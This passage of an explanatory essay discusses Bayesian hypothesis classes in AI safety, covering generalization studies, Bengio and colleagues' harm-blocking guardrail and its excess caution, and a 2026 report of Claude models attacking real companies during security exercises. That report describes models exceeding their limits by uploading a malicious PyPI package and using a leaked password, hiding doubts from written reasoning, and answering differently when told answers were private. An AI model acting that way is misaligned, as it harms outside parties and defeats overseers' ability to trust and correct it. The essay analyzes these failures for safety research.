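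The threshold is less impressive than it sounds, because in ten dimensions about 94% of directions lie within 120 degrees of a given one. These transformers had to generalize only to the remaining 6% or so. When the data were noisy, the threshold rose to about 135 degrees, which covers more than 99% of directions. But transformers trained within 45 degrees, which covers less than 1% of directions, already had some success outside their range.

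The two studies may differ because one simple method, least squares, solves every linear task, so training on enough of these tasks may lead a network to learn it. Training on a fixed grid doesn't similarly favor a method that works on scrambled grids. Whatever the explanation, engineers can't tell from the training mixture which hypotheses a network effectively has. They have to think of a particular hypothesis and then test for it.

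### A guardrail that needs a true theory

Some safety proposals rely directly on the truth being among the hypotheses. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) design a guardrail that blocks an agent's action if the risk of harm is too high. They compare it to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. Because one member is right, an action is safe enough if even the most worried member thinks it is.

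The guardrail has a countable list of theories, and the true theory $i^*$ has a positive prior weight $P(i^*)$. It ranks the theories by their current weight, and keeps each one that has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. Call the set it keeps $I^\alpha_t$. If $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds at every time $t$ and for every action $x$:

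$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, i^*) \;\leq\; \max_{i \in I^\alpha_t} P(\text{harm} \mid x, i)$$

Both sides also take into account everything observed so far. The proof relies on evidence being unlikely to count heavily against a true theory. The chance that the theory's weight ever falls below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. If the true theory starts with 1/1,000 of the weight, there is at least a 99% chance that it always keeps at least 1/100,000, so a guardrail with a slightly smaller $\alpha$ will always consult it. The observations don't have to be independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it sees next.

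The guarantee can require excessive caution even when the assumption holds. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a slot machine with ten arms that explodes if it pays out too much. The guardrail considered 1,024 equally likely theories, which always included the true one. A 99% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00001, but with $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behavior might limit the excess caution.

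If none of the theories is true, the proof no longer applies. When the observations are independent, the weight concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence, and the guardrail bases its risk estimate on those. In the earlier catastrophe example, model A understated the risk but was typically favored by 2 million to 1 after 1,000 records with one catastrophe. A guardrail with $\alpha$ set to 1/100,000 would drop model B, which gave the correct risk, and report a thousandth of the true risk. Bengio and colleagues list guarantees for theories that explain only part of the world as an open problem. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are one attempt to solve it, but efficient learners exist only for special cases so far.

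A successor proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), still assumes that at least one of the reasoner's models is correct. It describes a network that estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language, including statements about harm, and whose training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. The network's target is an ideal Bayesian posterior over causal models. The paper supports its assumption by allowing these models to be programs of any length, since such programs can express every known scientific theory. That is a good reason to expect the ideal reasoner to have a true hypothesis if the world is computable. But a network of limited size has to approximate the ideal reasoner, and the paper leaves corrections for limited computing power to future work. The proposal also requires everything in the future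 to follow causal mechanisms that were already at work in the past.

The paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor to the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up at any level of training loss before training starts, and the second is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If the numbers were one in a billion and 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both numbers are small but doesn't measure them.

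A predictor counts as dangerous here if the probability that using it causes harm is unacceptably high under the ideal posterior. If the ideal posterior doesn't account for a hazard, a network that copies it perfectly will count as safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say their theorems don't settle whether the posterior would account for the relevant hazards. The theorem is meant to address a different danger, a network that systematically underestimates harm across many questions. Against unknown hazards, it provides another relative guarantee, which compares the network only with the ideal posterior.

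### Models that treated the internet as a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The models were told that the exercises were simulated and had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

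The evidence indicates that Mythos 5 could represent the true hypothesis about its situation and recognize evidence for it, but gave it far too little weight, although at first the model appears to have lacked that hypothesis altogether. When researchers stopped a replay partway through and asked for the probability that its target was real, the model answered 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% when they asked why it was continuing. Separate copies of the model, shown the outputs from the incident one at a time, judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated about 1% of them that way.

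A Bayesian who gave the real internet a low starting weight would have corrected it quickly. If the weight began at 5% and each output was twice as likely if the internet was real as if it was simulated, ten independent outputs would bring the odds to about 54 to 1 in favor of the real internet. However, another of the models, an internal research model, decided that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. A perfect replica would produce the same outputs as the real internet, so no output could count against it, and the only reason to reject it would be its initial implausibility. This model had also read its evidence selectively, taking 31% of it as signs of a real system, while a separate copy of the model put the figure at 66%.

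"Weight" is a loose term here, because a language model has no explicit list of hypotheses and its answers depend on how people ask. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm about twice as often when told in the question that its answer would be private. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity found weak evidence of doubts that its written reasoning left out. Both results are further signs that the true hypothesis was present.

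Giving more weight to the possibility that the company was real might not have been enough. If attacking a real company is 100 times as bad as solving the exercise is good, even a 5% chance that the company is real should stop the attack. Researchers replayed the point just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload and added signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model said the system was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped that line of attack completely, and in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package. So at least part of the problem was how the model used its beliefs to choose actions, which a wider hypothesis class wouldn't have fixed.

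Anthropic's own testing is a better example of a missing hypothesis. Before these incidents, the company had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. The models had passed the existing tests, and the results did not suggest they would misbehave this severely.

Retraining seems to have helped since. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.
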